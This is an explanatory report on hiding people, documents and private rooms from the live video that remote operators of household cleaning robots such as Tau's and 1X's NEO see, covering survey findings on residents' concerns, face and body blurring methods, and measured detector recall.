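# Redacting people and private spaces from the video that remote robot operators see

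## Remote operators in the home and what residents want hidden

Some household robots work by teleoperation, which means that an operator elsewhere controls the robot using its camera images and other sensor data. The operator sees inside the home throughout the session. Redaction is any change to the video, before the operator sees it, that hides people, things or places. Examples include blurring a face and replacing the colour picture with one that shows only distances. Every form of redaction also removes information the operator could use, so researchers speak of a privacy-utility trade-off between how much a view hides and how well the operator can work with it.

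Suppose a woman in San Francisco books an hour's cleaning from Tau Robotics, a company that sends humanoid robots to people's homes. Staff bring the robot to her door, and an operator in the company's own building wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Tau requires an adult to stay for the whole visit, so the woman is at home, and the operator sees her face when she comes into the kitchen. He also sees the name of her bank on a letter lying on the counter that the robot is about to wipe. She left the bathroom out of the booking and he keeps the robot out of it, but the door is open, and from the hall he can see the shelf with her medicines. He has followed every instruction and still seen part of a room that she thought was closed to him. A flatmate or a guest would also have been in view, without having agreed to anything, so "resident" here means anyone living in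 or visiting the home, whether or not they own or hired the robot.

### Why home robots have operators

Robots still can't do most housework on their own. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed robots' abilities in 2026, found that companies had deployed autonomous navigation commercially, for example in food delivery and warehouse transport, but had not yet done the same for most household tasks. In August 2026, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that his company's robot did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly directed it.

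The chores that need a remote operator are often in private rooms. According to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, Tau's robot needs the operator's help to fill and empty the dishwasher, make the bed, change the sheets, clean the toilet and scrub the bathtub. A resident who keeps the operator out of bedrooms and bathrooms loses help with all of these chores except the dishwasher.

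Companies also want the recordings as training data. Language models learned from text on the web, but there is no comparable store of robots doing housework, as Tau's investor explains in Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*. An operator who cleans a kitchen through a robot also produces an example for a model to imitate, made up of the camera images, the positions and forces of the joints, and the operator's commands. The company therefore has a reason to keep the video sharp and store it for a long time, and both conflict with redaction.

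Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) had earlier pointed out, in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, that remote workers could live anywhere, do night jobs during their own daytime and save the cost of travel, and that people can recognise and handle objects that computer vision cannot. They also described an early project in which the robotics company Willow Garage had workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, steer robots. Willow Garage shut the project down partly over privacy.

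Some companies now advertise robots that work without remote operators. Gatsby, another San Francisco start-up, launched a cleaning service in May 2026 at $150 a visit and says that no person drives the robot live, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Koch expects to phase out Tau's operators around 2028 or 2029.

### NEO: sessions by appointment

NEO is a humanoid robot made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. For jobs that the robot has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely, a service the company calls Expert Mode. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* gives the fullest account of the controls. The employee works in the United States and can connect only after the owner schedules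 a session and then lets them in by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the employee is connected. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye height, and steers with a virtual-reality headset.

To limit what the employee can see, 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark no-go zones, areas on the robot's map that it may not enter. (In some designs, the robot may not show these areas either.) SMARTmania's writer noticed that both controls have limits. Blurring a face leaves the rest of the home visible, including the letters on the table. A robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it even without an operator, so the owner loses that service. As the open door in the example above shows, a rule about where the robot may go does not by itself limit what its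 cameras can see from the hall.

Owners can also refuse to share data for training. 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, tells owners they can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. But the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview carried in Mint's *I tried the robot that’s coming to live with you* that buyers accept a "social contract", since the company cannot improve the product without their data. The two statements are compatible if 1X expects owners to share data but gives them the right to refuse. Refusing to share data for training is separate from what the employee sees during a live session.

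The public evidence about NEO so far is mostly about chores. The Journal's reporter spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters, where it took five minutes to put a fork and two plastic glasses in a dishwasher and close the door, and two minutes to fold a sweater. A person in a headset controlled it throughout, and Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously. Public information about the blurring and no-go zones comes from 1X's descriptions, not from measurements in homes. The key measure for blurring is recall, the share of what should be hidden that a detector finds, and buyers have no recall figure for NEO.

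Late in 2026, it is also still unclear whether any customer has a NEO, so the controls are best read as a specification. On 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that full-scale production had begun at its factory in Hayward, California, that finished robots were going to its laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. The company had sold its first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of opening orders. SMARTmania's later article still refers to the first owners in the future tense and puts deliveries outside the United States in 2027 at the earliest.

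### Tau: an operator at every visit

Tau's service, by contrast, opened to the public in San Francisco in late July 2026, by invitation, at $30 an hour. Euronews (2026) reported that the robots had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums by early September, and the company counted a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. It now charges $60 for a weekly visit with two robots or $100 for a single visit.

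In *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, the local television station KTVU quoted Tau's website at length. Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record continuously. One trained operator controls the robot and watches the live video for the whole visit. The operator can speak to the resident through a loudspeaker but cannot hear the reply, because the microphones are off. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can declare any other room, area or object off-limits.

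Faces, however, stay as the cameras record them. Tau tells customers that "there is no separate, sanitized copy" of the footage and that its models learn from unblurred faces. It promises not to run facial recognition on them, build face templates or match faces between visits. These promises restrict how the company uses images of faces but don't hide the faces, so an operator can still recognise a visitor they know.

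Tau's off-limits rule, as described, depends on the operator following instructions. Tau says that it gives the operator the customer's instructions before the visit and that the operator "does not take the robot into excluded areas", but it describes nothing that would stop an operator who forgot them or misjudged which door led to the bedroom. NEO's zones, if they work as advertised, would limit the robot's own navigation. Both rules concern where the robot goes, and neither, as described, would have hidden the shelf of medicines.

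How well the service cleans is easier to establish, because a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked it without at first identifying themselves. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes the results. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Cornelia Weinzierl, a co-founder of Tau, said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. These mistakes happened even though the operator's view was not blurred or masked, so any accuracy lost to redaction would add to them.

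Weinzierl also said that the robot can now vacuum and mop without human help. Koch had said in August that people mostly told it where to vacuum, so the robot may have improved over the autumn, or the two founders may define "without human help" differently. An operator who supervises the robot while it vacuums by itself sees the same living room as one who steers it, so this autonomy protects a resident's privacy less than it might seem to.

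### From the camera to the archive

The route each video frame takes determines where someone can see the home and where software can hide it.

NEO has two cameras in its head. Tau's robot has cameras on its wrists as well, so when a hand lifts a letter off the counter, it also brings a lens close to the text. Some robots also record depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance from the camera and no colour or texture. Tau keeps depth and spatial data alongside the video, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), together with telemetry (the robot's readings about itself) and every movement the operator commands. Blurring only the colour video would therefore leave the depth and spatial data as a second record of the rooms and their contents.

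The computer inside the robot then receives the original video, meaning the camera output before any redaction. NEO uses an Nvidia Jetson Thor, which 1X says can run perception and safety functions without much help from remote servers. Software on such a computer could find and cover a face before the frame leaves the home. The robot can still use the full picture to avoid obstacles while the operator sees a reduced one.

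The frame then crosses a network to the operator's station and appears in a headset, while the operator's movements travel back as commands. The operator reacts to what the headset shows, so if redaction delays each frame, it also delays every correction of the hand. The viewing software at the station can still redact the frame, and the operator would see the same blurred face as if it had been redacted earlier. But by then the unredacted frame has left the home, and anyone with access to the connection or the station's computer could reach it.

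The last stage is storage. The operator uses the live video for an hour, but Tau also archives a copy and uses it for training. A service could therefore blur everything its operators see and still keep a sharp recording of the same hour. Tau keeps the archived copy indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. It restricts live video to operator stations inside its own facility but allows remote access to stored video. If a customer asks for deletion after training, Tau stops using the footage but cannot remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

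### Three degrees of hiding

To say that a system "hides" a letter can mean several things. Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015), in *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, separated them by what the remote person can still work out. Under "can't tell", the operator does not know that the thing is there at all. Under "can't observe", the operator may know that something is there but cannot perceive what it is. Under "can't discern", the operator knows what kind of thing it is and cannot make out which one or what is on it. Their examples cover people and tables at every degree:

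| Degree | A person in the room | Things on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell | The operator does not know that anyone is present | The table looks empty |
| Can't observe | The operator sees a shape and cannot identify it as a person | The operator cannot see what types of object are there |
| Can't discern | The operator sees a person without facial features | The operator sees documents and cannot read them |

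Hubers and colleagues built a scene in an office for each degree of redaction. If the redaction worked, viewers of one video would report no valuables in a room that held two laptops, a television and a desktop computer. In another, they would see nothing beyond an open doorway. In the last, which used the mildest degree, they would count four books on a shelf and be able to read two of the titles, but not the other two, *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The mildest degree is often the right one. Someone tidying a shelf, for example, needs to know that there is a book, how big it is and where it ends, but not its title.

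A stronger degree of hiding can make accidents more likely. A black rectangle over a laptop keeps the operator from seeing it but reveals that the resident has something worth covering, so a household worried about theft may want "can't tell". To achieve that, software has to paint in a plausible empty table where the laptop was, and an operator who believes the table is empty may put a bucket down on the laptop. The danger is clearer with people. An operator who can't see a face can still steer around the person, but one who can't tell that anyone is in the room has to trust the robot to stop. Tau relies on its operators to notice people. Koch told CBS News that they watch to keep people and robots from getting too close, and can make the robot lie down if something goes wrong.

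All of these are limits on observation. Hubers and colleagues distinguish them from physical limits, which bar the robot from entering an area or touching an object. The room controls that 1X and Tau advertise are physical limits. NEO's blurring of people is meant to achieve "can't discern", but neither company advertises any degree of hiding for a letter on the table. A Tau customer could declare the letter off-limits to the operator, but the operator would still see it.

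### Who is watching

How much redaction the video needs depends on the viewer a resident has in mind. The most likely viewer is an honest operator who sees private things by accident. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave CBS News the example of receipts and bills that lie in view while the robot works. Such an operator isn't looking for private details, so a moderate blur is enough, and if the software misses a face in an occasional frame, the harm is limited.

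An operator who snoops is a harder case because he can move the robot. Hubers and colleagues observe that someone on a video call sees only what the other side points the camera at, and that a person who wants privacy in the shower can leave the laptop outside. A mobile robot's operator points the camera himself. He can go back for a second look at the desk, approach a blurred page until the letters are large enough to read through the blur, or wait for a frame in which the detector fails. He can also handle objects through the robot, and TechRadar's writer raised the prospect of a remote-controlled ransacking of the home. Butler and colleagues thought that residents might worry more about a remote worker than about a cleaner who comes in person, because distance makes the worker anonymous.

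Tau relies on supervision to deter operators from snooping. Its operators are background-checked employees who work on site in San Francisco, PYMNTS reported, and an adult in the home can stop the visit at any moment. These measures probably discourage misconduct, but they don't prevent operators from accidentally seeing something private.

Other people have access to the video but never steer the robot. At Tau these include supervisors and support staff when there is a complaint or a safety problem, the engineering team, and outside firms that store and process data, among them a labelling contractor with view-only access. Intruders who break into the company's systems can also become viewers. None of these viewers can move the camera, but they can pause a recording, enlarge it, compare it with earlier ones and run software on it, which an operator can hardly do while controlling the robot.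 They pose most of the risk of re-identification, which means working out from redacted data who a person is or which home it shows. A blur that satisfies a resident who is thinking of an honest operator may be far too weak against someone who has the recording and hours to study it.

### What residents say they want hidden

In their first survey, a web form, Butler and colleagues at the University of Washington described a teleoperated robot in the home and showed a picture of one, a wheeled machine with a single arm. They began with a deliberately general question about what would concern respondents about such a robot. They mentioned privacy only afterwards, so the first answers show what came to mind unprompted.

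Of the 50 respondents, 22 (44%) mentioned privacy and 18 (36%) mentioned harm to people or property. Thirteen mentioned burglary or other threats to the security of the home, 12 feared that the robot would do its tasks badly, and 7 mentioned leaks of sensitive information such as financial details. In total, 26 respondents mentioned privacy, leaks or both. Hackers came up 5 times. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into these categories and agreed closely.

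The top two concerns, privacy and harm, are hard to address together because hiding more from a well-meaning operator makes him more likely to break something or hurt someone. Butler and colleagues equated this tension with the privacy-utility trade-off and went on to test filters on people steering a robot. Privacy's lead of four people over harm could easily be chance, since with 50 respondents even a perfectly random sample would leave a margin of about 14 percentage points either side of the 44%.

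The respondents then rated their concern about particular rooms, objects and kinds of information from 1 to 5. They were significantly more concerned about the bedroom and the bathroom than about the living room and the kitchen. A bank statement worried them more than jewellery, and jewellery more than deodorant. Financial information and personal identification ranked above personal habits and gender. Respondents feared data theft and embarrassing material on the web, but worried little about targeted advertising. Butler and colleagues interpret this to mean that people prefer to guard against harms they can picture concretely.

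These answers support some of the two services' controls more than others. Keeping bedrooms and bathrooms closed by default, as Tau does, fits the room ratings well. Blurring people, NEO's main visual control, does not hide a bank statement. Butler and colleagues noticed that the most sensitive items in their survey, including bank statements and credit cards, reveal information mainly through text, and concluded that a filter that makes text unreadable would greatly improve privacy. The kitchen may also be more sensitive than its low rating suggests, because many households leave their post there.

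The sample was narrow: all 50 participants were volunteers who answered an email at one American university. Their average age was 28, though the oldest was 71. On a standard questionnaire about attitudes to privacy, 21 counted as "fundamentalists" and only 4 as "unconcerned", which the researchers judged to be slightly more worried than the general public. The survey is more than ten years old, and none of the participants' answers were based on living with such a robot. The results are weak evidence of how a parent, a cleaner's other clients, or a frail person who depends on the robot for daily care would weigh the same things. The percentages may not apply more widely, though the contrast between bathroom and kitchen seems likely to.

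People may also not be able to list in advance what they want hidden. Respondents said they feared embarrassing information reaching the web, but they gave low ratings to information about their habits and untidiness, which could embarrass them. One 29-year-old woman wrote that she had not thought of credit cards or mail as a privacy concern until she was asked about them, and that she could now see how a robot might "steal" her identity. Tau asks its customers to name off-limits rooms and objects before the visit, and NEO's owners are to mark their zones on a map. Someone who had not thought of mail as a privacy concern would not know to keep it out of view.

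## Blurring faces and bodies

Software can look for people in every frame, so a resident does not have to list them in advance as things to hide. Selective masking detects particular things, such as faces, and hides only those. The rest of the picture stays sharp, so the operator can still find a dishcloth, but the operator also sees anything the detector misses. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025), a paper on factory cameras, counts a single missed person as a complete privacy leak.

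### The steps on the robot

*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) runs the whole sequence on a phone. The system lets bystanders signal that they want their faces blurred, for instance by swiping a hand. A robot's computer would follow much the same steps.

A neural network first searches the frame for faces and returns a rectangle and a confidence score for each one. Whoever sets up the software chooses the lowest score that counts. With a lower threshold, the software finds more faces but also blurs more things that are not faces. The phone's detector needs a face to be at least about 20 by 20 pixels, which is the size of a face around 10 metres from its camera.

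Some systems blur a rectangle around each face. One is the second generation of Meta's *EgoBlur*, free software that also blurs number plates in video from head-worn cameras. Other systems trace the outline of what they hide. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) uses a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, such as "person" or "face". A second model fits a three-dimensional body to each person to find where the head is and which way it points. The mask covers the head from hair to chin and leaves the neck and shoulders visible.

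The phone software then tracks faces from one frame to the next by comparing the centre of each rectangle with those in the previous frame and treating the nearest as the same face. It keeps a record of each face for up to a second after last detecting it. The graphics chip covers the area. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, while an opaque fill discards the original pixels.

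Finally, the software compresses the altered frame and sends it. It has to cover faces and bodies before this step. For *RoboCap-10k*, a collection of 10,000 hours of video from cameras in workers' hats, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) encoded the public files from the blurred frames and withheld the originals. CommonPool, a huge set of images from the web, instead comes with a list of face positions, and the download script blurs those areas by default, according to the audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Users can switch the blurring off or use the list to cut the faces out. A robot that sent sharp video with a list of areas to blur would have the same flaw.

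Each frame has to be processed within about 33 milliseconds for the operator to see 30 frames a second. Meta gives EgoBlur's detection time for a two-megapixel colour image as about 21 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor is fast enough for one camera, but it would need about 63 milliseconds to process three cameras one after another, as on a robot with a lens on its head and each wrist. The phone keeps up until eight faces are in view, which is enough for most homes, although a robot's computer also has to control the robot at the same time. Google Cloud's *Person blur guide* describes a model that runs at five frames a second, and Buettner and colleagues' method takes about 3 seconds per frame, roughly 90 times too long for live use.

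### What each cover hides

| Cover | What it hides | What the operator can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Box over the face | Facial features and expression | Presence, build, gait, clothing, bare skin |
| Blur or opaque mask over the whole body | Face, expression and clothing detail; nudity if the mask is opaque | Presence, position, height, rough build, some of the gait |
| Silhouette or stick figure | Face, expression, skin, the colour and pattern of clothes | Presence, posture, gait; a silhouette also shows build |
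| Synthetic face | The real face and expression | Presence, head direction, build, gait, clothing, bare skin |
| Painting the person out | Everything, including presence, if the mask is complete | Shadows and reflections outside the mask |

None of these covers changes the sound, so an operator who can hear the resident may still recognise their voice. Tau avoids this risk by leaving the microphones off.

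Published accounts differ on how much of a person NEO will blur. The Robot Report says it can blur the faces of people it interacts with, while The Jerusalem Post says it can blur figures so that the operator cannot see them. If only the face is blurred, a guest's build and clothes stay visible, which may be enough for people who know the guest to recognize them. Software can also identify people this way. Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) found in *ReGenHuman* that a body-recognition program still ranked the right person first every time after face-only blurring.

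A blur over the whole body may also hide less than a resident expects. Blurring averages neighbouring colours, so a large area of bare skin stays skin-coloured, and an operator could tell that someone is undressed. An opaque mask avoids this.

Sun and colleagues' method produces something close to the silhouette and stick figure as an intermediate step. It fills each person's outline with flat grey and draws a skeleton of the joints on top, leaving the real room around it. An operator could tell from this frame where the resident is and whether she is bending or reaching. A video generator then paints a new, realistic person over the grey shape. The generator works on all the frames of a clip together, so it could not deliver the first frame until the robot had recorded the last, which rules it out for live steering.

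Synthetic faces can be generated one frame at a time, and they show where someone is looking better than a blur does. On Buettner and colleagues' own street recordings, software estimates of head direction were typically off by 3.3 degrees with a synthetic face and 5.4 degrees with a blur. The replacement adds about 4 seconds per frame, and details of the synthetic face can change between frames. The method preserves head direction but not expression, so an operator might see a calm face on a frightened person.

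Of the covers in the table, only painting the person out can hide that someone is there. This is the "can't tell" degree, and it carries the same risk of collisions. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) describes one version, which fills each masked area using the pixels just outside it.

### Exposure over ten seconds

A resident who takes 10 seconds to cross a room appears in 300 frames of video at 30 frames a second. A detector with 99% recall in each frame misses her in about 3 of them on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one exposed frame is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At 99.9% recall, the detector misses her in an average of 0.3 frames, and the chance of at least one exposed frame is about 26%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a recall of about 99.997%.

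The same arithmetic applies to the method in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which blurs live robot video under a rule such as "if there is a person, show no face" and tries to guarantee that the rule holds. Comparing the detector's scores with labelled images gives a minimum probability that the detector is right about a frame. The method then multiplies the guarantee for the video so far by the guarantee for each new frame, so if every frame contributed 99%, the guarantee would fall to about 5% after 300 frames. In the paper's tests, the video satisfied the rule 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the scenario. The calibration also assumes that the labelled images resemble what the robot will see, which may well be untrue in a stranger's home.

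A detector's misses in successive frames are not independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting something depends mostly on features of the object and its surroundings, which persist from one moment to the next. In its example, a detector follows a car for some time, then loses it for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light, before finding it again. Similarly, a face in shadow will usually still be in shadow a thirtieth of a second later. Isolated misses also happen. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector loses for a single frame between two good detections.

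When misses cluster, fewer crossings expose a face, but each exposure lasts longer. Suppose that all the misses come in runs of one second, or 30 frames. At 99% recall, the average is still 3 exposed frames per crossing, but only about one crossing in ten has any exposure. At 99.9%, only about one in a hundred does. When a run does occur, the face is clear for a whole second, which is long enough for an operator to recognise a neighbour. An operator busy cleaning might not notice a single exposed frame, although someone with the recording could pause on it.

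The average also hides differences between people. A detector with 99% recall overall could find most residents in every frame but miss one resident for half of every visit.

### Measured error rates

Published recall on moving, first-person video is well below 99%. Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023), in *EgoBlur*, tested the first generation of Meta's software on video from the company's research glasses, in which people had marked 23,242 faces by hand:

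| Faces in the video | Recall, colour camera | Recall, greyscale cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Not facing the camera | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Partly hidden | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| In poor light | 85.4% | 75.8% |
| Cut off by the edge of the frame | 43.0% | 50.2% |

At 93.8%, the resident crossing the room would be exposed in about 19 of her 300 frames. The last row matters most for a robot because people enter from the side of the picture and the robot keeps turning its head.

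Meta made the second-generation face model by training the first one further on 250,000 images, 160,000 of them from newer glasses. Meta names the datasets it used to test the new model but gives no recall figure.

Recall depends heavily on the camera. Raina and colleagues measured a recall of 99.8% for RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, on videos of paid participants and 90.5% on colour video from the glasses. On video from the hat cameras, Hughes and colleagues measured 25.1% with a strict limit on false detections and 29.8% with a looser one. They say recall was low because ordinary detectors learn from photographs taken at eye level, while a hat camera's fisheye lens shows faces from above, small, and distorted at the edge of the image. NEO's wide-angle cameras and the cameras on the wrists of Tau's robot could cause some of the same problems.

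Hughes and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of their footage. In their November 2026 results, at the setting used for the public release, it found 77.3% of faces in recordings it wasn't trained on, so even a detector built for the team's own cameras missed almost a quarter of faces before tracking. It found 71.2% of faces in the outer part of the image and 51.1% of faces only 24 to 32 pixels in size.

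The best recent figures come from street footage. Buettner and colleagues count a face as protected only if the blur covers at least 80% of its box. By that measure, their method protected 97.1% of faces in their own recordings and 97.8% in a public set of driving images, while the original EgoBlur at its default threshold protected 42.7% in the recordings. Lowering EgoBlur's threshold raised this to 59.9% but increased false blurs from 3 to 148 over 300 frames. EgoBlur's makers did not design it for use on cars and bicycles, so its low score doesn't predict how well it would work in a living room. But the result shows that a buyer can't apply a recall figure from one kind of camera to another.

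Raina and colleagues found that EgoBlur's recall stayed between 99.7% and 99.9% across every skin-tone group in videos of paid participants. Those videos were easy, however. MediaPipe, a lightweight face detector built for speed, scored 99% on them but 53% on colour video from the glasses. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal a difference between skin-tone groups that appears only in dim light or at an angle. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), another first-person collection, reports that most detectors did worse on non-white and non-adult faces, though RetinaFace held up well. An internal audit put RetinaFace's recall at over 87% in about 3,000 of the most challenging sessions.

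To mask a whole body, the software must first detect the person. The evidence of uneven performance is stronger here, though most of it comes from research on self-driving cars. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a general-purpose detector did worse for every skin tone as the researchers darkened the images. In photographs taken in good light, it did better for people with lighter skin, but in those taken in dim light it did about equally well for both groups.

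### Reducing the exposed frames

Researchers who publish video can check the blurring before release. For *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a first-person video dataset, the team ran EgoBlur and other automated tools, then looked through the results for faces the tools had missed. There is no time to do this with a live feed, and the person checking would be another stranger looking at the resident.

Combining detectors improves recall. When Buettner and colleagues switched off their system's direct face search, recall on their own recordings fell from 97.1% to 75.4%. When they instead switched off the part that works out the head's position from the body, recall fell to 92.3%, so each part finds heads that the other misses. If the body model fails, the software blurs the top quarter of the rectangle around the person, a crude rule that a robot could run much faster. Every extra model still uses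 some of the 33 milliseconds.

Tracking works best over short gaps in detection. If the detector loses a face for one frame, the software can keep the blur where the face was, or where its movement suggests it should be. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's software retains a face for one second. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second, the pace in their tests, moves more than a metre in that time, so a blur left in the old position would miss the person's face.

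Tracking forwards also can't cover a face before the first detection. Hughes and colleagues therefore track backwards as well, so that once the software detects a face, it also covers that face in earlier frames. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, adds a second detector and tracks in both directions because EgoBlur may miss faces that are in profile or partly hidden. On a recording, this takes only extra computing time. On live video, the robot has to hold frames back until later ones arrive. At 30 frames per second, a 10-frame buffer would protect someone whose face is detected within a third of a second of appearing, but the operator would see everything a third of a second late, including a glass starting to tip over.

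Larger masks cover more of a face when the detector has located it badly. UrbanAnonymizer, one of the tools Buettner and colleagues tested, found 99.1% of the faces in the driving images. For 17% of them, it left more than a fifth of the face uncovered, even though it enlarges its boxes by 20%. Hughes and colleagues enlarge theirs by only 15%, because a wider blur would spread onto nearby hands.

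Lowering the detection threshold involves a similar choice. Hughes and colleagues could have raised their own detector's recall from 77.3% to 87.7%, and from 51.1% to 69.8% for the smallest faces, by accepting one false detection every five frames instead of one every twenty. They chose the stricter setting because false detections often fall on the hands or the object being handled. They were preparing training data. A service that put residents first might choose the lower threshold, but blurs would then flicker over the objects its operators were trying to pick up.

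### A child, a mirror, a photograph and a towel

Several of these weaknesses apply to a small child playing on the floor. NEO's cameras are at about an adult's eye height, so from nearby they see the top of the child's head, and from across the room the face is small. A detector that performed as Hughes and colleagues' does on its smallest faces would miss the child in nearly 150 of 300 frames before tracking. Raina and colleagues' age groups start at 18, so their even results across ages don't cover children. A system that masks whole bodies could also miss the child. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing detectors it covered missed children more often than adults. It suggests this is because children are smaller, run, play and bend down, and appear in fewer training images. Those detectors are old, but a crawling toddler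 looks even less like a pedestrian than a walking child does.

In a trial with fixed cameras, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) found that a carried infant's face is usually turned away or pressed against the carrier. There may be no face to cover in most frames before one suddenly appears. A simple check for a small figure inside the outline of a larger one responded to carried infants, so a mask based on bodies could cover both people before the baby turns round.

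Mirrors add a second image of a person, which the detector has to find separately. If a resident stands 1 metre from the mirror and the robot 2 metres from it, the reflection looks as small as a person 3 metres away. Buettner and colleagues report that their method finds faces in mirrors only when the faces are large enough. A robot could therefore mask the resident herself but still send video of her face in a hall mirror. If the system paints people out of the video, a missed reflection would also reveal that someone is there. A mirror can also show a person outside the camera's direct view, such as someone behind the bathroom door.

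Family photographs ought to be easier, since ordinary detectors learn from posed faces at eye level. The main obstacle is size. A face printed at a seventh of life size would shrink to the phone detector's 20-pixel limit at about 1.4 metres, so the robot might blur a portrait while dusting the shelf but leave it clear from the sofa, though an operator would also see less detail from there. The designer also has to decide whether to blur printed faces at all. Buettner and colleagues left out posters and screens when they marked the faces in their own recordings, so their 97.1% does not measure how well the method covers pictures of people.

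Even a perfect face blur is not enough for someone partly undressed, because the body stays in view. Choi and colleagues mention a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that took pictures of a person in a toilet room. An opaque mask over the whole body would hide the skin, provided that the detector found the person. The recall figures above come from footage from streets, workplaces and research glasses, where people are normally dressed, so they are weak evidence that a detector would find a resident in a towel. She is also likely to appear suddenly and half behind a door, and partial views are hard for at least face detectors. One exposed frame would do her more harm than a glimpse of her face in the kitchen, so a detector that misses even one frame in a thousand is a poor safeguard. Keeping the camera from seeing into the room would be safer.

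## Masking documents, screens and other objects

A letter on a kitchen counter is in one way easier to mask than a moving person, because it stays still and the software gets many chances to find it. But the objects a household wants hidden vary in appearance more than faces do, so they are harder to recognize. They include bank statements, laptops, pills and even house keys, which, as Butler and colleagues point out, someone could copy from a photograph.

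Most of these objects carry text. In *BIV-Priv-Seg*, Tseng, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied 1,028 photographs by people who are blind or have low vision. The photographers aimed at props representing 16 kinds of private object, such as addressed letters, prescriptions and pregnancy tests. Text-reading software found writing on 74.5% of the objects.

The text is often the most damaging part as well. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used 5,906 news stories about identity theft to score types of personal information by the harm that followed their exposure. Names, addresses and US Social Security numbers scored especially high, because thieves can use them to get more information. A thief who learns an address, for example, can steal the post. The scores reflect financial loss, so they don't measure other harms, such as the embarrassment of having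 a positive pregnancy test seen.

### Finding text and screens

Software can hide text without interpreting it. A text detector marks every area that contains lines of characters, and the robot covers those areas. This also hides labels the operator needs, so he might mistake oven cleaner for washing-up liquid.

Software has to read text to hide only the private parts. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) describes the usual steps in a study of ultrasound pictures from the web. The software enlarges small images, a free program called Tesseract recognises the characters, and another called Presidio picks out names, places, dates and phone numbers. Errors in one step affect the next. For example, if Tesseract turns a surname into a string of symbols, Presidio cannot detect the name.

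Pictures from a robot are likely to be hard to read because nobody frames them around the document. Many photographs taken by blind people are also hard to read, as they are often blurred, dim or distant, and Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues found that ordinary text-recognition software often fails on them. Their own system finds the whole document and turns it upright before running two text recognizers on it. Even so, a person can sometimes read a half-blurred surname that software cannot. Masking only the text that software can read would leave that surname exposed, so it is safer to cover everything that looks like text.

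Screens are simpler to cover, since the software can mask the whole display whatever is on it. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) suggests the less drastic step of lowering the picture's resolution as the robot approaches a sensitive object such as a screen or an identity document.

### Lists, marks and maps

For objects without text, a service could give the robot a list of forbidden objects, but whoever writes the list has to anticipate what households own. In *What You Mark is What Apps See*, Raval, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) doubted that designers could anticipate this, and thought it unclear how to build a practical detector for meeting notes or sales figures.

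Private objects have also been hard for detectors to locate. Tseng and colleagues gave one detector a single labelled example of each kind of object, and it scored about 25 out of 100 on a standard measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With ten examples it scored 52. Models that combine vision and language did best but still fell short of people. The models had the most difficulty with small, inconspicuous objects without text, and with recognising that a picture contained nothing private.

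Residents can instead mark private things themselves, as Butler and colleagues suggested. A project page from Oregon State University describes markers that a robot could spot easily. For instance, a resident might put her pills on a coloured mat, and the software would paint over any small item on the mat in the mat's colour, so the operator would not know it was there.

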